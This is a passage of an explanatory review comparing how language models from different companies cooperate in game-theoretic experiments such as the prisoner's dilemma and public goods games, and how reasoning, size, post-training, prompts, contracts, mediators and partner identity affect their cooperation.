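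Part of the change since Li and Shirado's study probably comes from the prompts. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in their prisoner's dilemma and about 47% in *CoopEval*'s. *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own points and asked all of them except the non-reasoning Gemini to think step by step. Li and Shirado found that writing out steps makes GPT-4o less cooperative. The instruction to maximise points might also make a model defect when it would cooperate under a neutral prompt.

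Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, is the best evidence that newer models can defect without working through the problem first. *CoopEval* suggests that companies may now train all their models, including those that answer immediately, on reasoning text written by earlier models. Running Li and Shirado's original prompts on newer pairs of models would show how much of the change comes from the models themselves.

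### When the rules reward cooperation

The same six models cooperated much more when *CoopEval* changed the rules of the games. One change lets players agree on a contract, which might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

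Another change adds a mediator that players can choose to let act for them. One possible mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting independently earns 1. The models propose contracts or mediators themselves and then vote on which to use.

Other versions repeat the game, with an 80% chance of another round. Players either keep the same partners or meet new ones each round and see a record of what those partners did before. The table gives cooperation rates calculated from the average payoffs, followed by *CoopEval*'s combined score for four dilemmas. The score is 0% when everyone earns what they would if all defected and 100% when they earn what they would if all cooperated.

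| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Combined score, four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no changes | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Repeated with the same partners | 77% | 33% | 59% |
| New partners, with their own records | 41% | 17% | 32% |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 36% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 80% |

Contracts raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by about 75 points, far more than the gap between any two models in the one-round game. Repeating the game helped much less when partners changed. One reason may be that the models didn't reward a good reputation. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history.

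*CoopEval* also simulated users who gradually switch to models that earn more. With no change to the rules, this selection lowered the combined score from 7% to 2%. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, the score rose to at least 99%. Selection among the same models can therefore favour opposite behaviour, depending on the rules.

With a mediator available, OpenAI's two models performed very differently. GPT-5.2 earned a combined score of 76%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 86% and the 85% to 87% of the two Gemini versions, while GPT-4o earned only 24%, partly because it often failed to delegate. But both OpenAI models tended to defect in the first round of repeated public goods games, as Qwen did, and both struggled in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. These similarities could reflect a provider effect, though two models from one company aren't enough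 to establish it. The two Gemini versions add little evidence because they are the same model with reasoning on and off.

### Size

Size has no consistent effect on cooperation in these studies. In the games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, GPT-4o mini contributed 1.2 tokens more than GPT-4o, a much smaller difference than the one between OpenAI's reasoning and non-reasoning models. But GPT-4o mini chose to join the group that allowed rewards and punishments only 59% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite a study by Piatti and colleagues in which small models often exhausted a shared resource.

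In Affonso's data, frontier models cooperated more than cheaper ones, but differences in their opponents seemed to explain much of that gap. The reasoning setting can also distort comparisons between tiers, because companies don't always offer the same settings in every tier.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B, which have about 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with Llama-8B and Mistral-7B. Four copies of the same model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly.

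In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured what Manoranjan and Gaikwad call the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone takes the polluting or passive option. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent could have earned more by changing only its own choice. When the agents could see all the payoffs and had no description of their role's motives, the Qwen models reached this outcome 65% to 90% of the time. Llama and Mistral did not, although they are close in size to the smaller Qwen model.

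In this experiment, the company predicted the outcome better than size did. But only one company had two models, so the experiment can't show whether other companies' models resemble each other across sizes. The outcome also depends on four agents choosing together, so these percentages aren't comparable with cooperation rates.

### Post-training

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and solve problems. Differences in this post-training could plausibly explain differences between companies. Affonso and Zúñiga Bolívar each suggest that post-training explains the stability of Anthropic's models, but neither study varies the training.

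To test the effect of training directly, researchers could reward one copy of a model for its own payoff and another copy for the group's, then give both new games. *CoopEval* cites two examples of fine-tuning, or further training, towards moral decisions: *Moral alignment for LLM agents* by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), and *Learning robust social strategies with large language models* by Piche and colleagues (2025).

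An experiment of this kind can show that training is enough to change cooperation when size and design stay the same, but not that a company's existing models cooperate because of similar training. Anthropic might have trained its models on fairness directly, or their cooperation might be a side effect of training them to be helpful. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need versions of Anthropic's models from before and after each stage of training.

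The reasoning comparisons provide some indirect evidence about training, since training a model to reason is a form of post-training. Both DeepSeek models in Li and Shirado's experiment build on DeepSeek V3, but only V3 itself ever cooperated. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 was much larger. If training caused most of that difference, one company's training methods can produce very different levels of cooperation within a year.

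*CoopEval* also argues that training for cooperation works only if the company or the user wants the agent to cooperate. Agents that learn from their own rewards in one-round dilemmas tend to end up defecting. In the simulation with unchanged rules, selection drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model. A company that trained its models to cooperate unconditionally might similarly lose users, unless the rules protected those models from exploitation.

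### Instructions and roles

The wording of a prompt can affect one company's models more than another's, as it did in the Moran experiments. Za and colleagues found that model families could respond in opposite ways to an instruction to be "rational". If an instruction makes one company's models more cooperative and another's less, the ranking of the two companies may depend on whether the prompt includes it.

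*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the language a prompt was written in sometimes affected behaviour as strongly as differences between the models did. A company whose customers write in several languages might therefore need to test its agent in each of them.

Giving an agent a role can also override the incentives. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad added descriptions of the four roles' motives to their environmental games, all four models almost stopped reaching the tragedy outcome, even though they could still see the payoffs. The large difference between Qwen and the other companies' models also disappeared. A researcher who tested only the prompts with role descriptions would have concluded that the companies' models behaved alike.

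The opposite change made Qwen-32B less likely to reach a Nash equilibrium in scenarios where the payoffs already favoured the environment. It reached one in 96% of those scenarios under one set of prompts but in only 17% when it had visible payoffs and no role descriptions, so showing a model the exact incentives doesn't ensure that it will act on them.

There is less evidence on the size of the stakes. In preliminary tests, Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more points to give, so they kept the number of points fixed in their repeated games. The tests used game points, so they may be weak evidence about an agent that handles a company's money.

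### Who the other player is

A model's cooperation also depends on what it knows or believes about its partner. In Li and Shirado's repeated public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o agents kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of four o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time. When two of each played together, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o became less cooperative and o1 became slightly more cooperative, so the average for a mixed group would misrepresent how either model plays with copies of itself.

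In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents because they benefited from others' contributions without matching them. But groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. After ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups had earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had GPT-4o play Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick play Qwen3 235B, in 20-round public goods games. They kept these pairings but varied whether they told the models that the opponent was "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was the same model as the player. They also told some models to prioritise the common good and others to prioritise their own payoff.

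When both players had instructions to serve the common good, all four models contributed less if told they were playing themselves, by 0.4 to 2.8 points out of 10. When both had selfish instructions, all four contributed more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. Long and Teplica write that contributions fell in both cases, but their table shows a rise for selfish pairs. The models came from four companies, yet under each type of instruction, being told they were playing themselves shifted all of them in the same direction.

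These effects mostly disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules each round and stopped asking for reasoning. Across all models and combinations of instructions, the average size of the shift fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and some shifts changed direction. Because they made all three changes at once, the results don't show which one mattered most.

Za and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the effects of a familiar name. In their experiments, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when the other player's choices seemed correlated with their own. Cooperation depended on the expected similarity of the choices, not on the other player's identity.

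Similarity might matter because a player may expect a similar opponent to make the same choice as it does. If it expects this with probability *s*, then with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, it expects 3*s* points if it cooperates and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) if it defects. Cooperating has the higher expected score when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to do the same.

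*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models by giving them a score for how similar their opponent was to them. The effect on cooperation varied greatly between models. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated even when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable, so merely mentioning similarity affected their choices. Similarity was much less effective at producing cooperation in groups of more than two.

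The scores might be unreliable in practice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also found that the data behind a score made little or no difference to cooperation, and that models consistently judged themselves highly similar to others after reading the others' reasoning. An agent could therefore trust an opponent whose choices turn out quite different from its own.

### Which causes look like provider or generation effects?

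Post-training is the most likely source of a provider effect, because a company can use similar methods for several releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating with reasoning switched on, and Anthropic's later large models were also the most cooperative in Affonso's games. These results are consistent with a lasting difference in training but don't prove one. If a company changes its methods, cooperation can instead differ greatly between its own models. The result will look like a generation effect if several companies make similar changes at about the same time.

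In early 2025, several companies sold reasoning and non-reasoning models side by side. In such cases, neither company nor generation captures the effect of reasoning well, because reasoning makes models from the same company and period behave differently. *CoopEval* suggests that companies now train all their models on reasoning text. If they do, the resulting change in behavior would appear as a difference between generations, even among models that answer immediately.

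Size belongs to neither label if a study tests the same tiers from every company and generation. Otherwise it can look like either.

When all models face the same prompts, partners and rules, those conditions can't by themselves make the models differ, but they can determine whether an existing difference is visible. With Li and Shirado's prompts, Anthropic's reasoning model cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas, and no other company's reasoning model did so in more than 16%. When *CoopEval* told models to maximise their own points in a single round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected, as did the other models.
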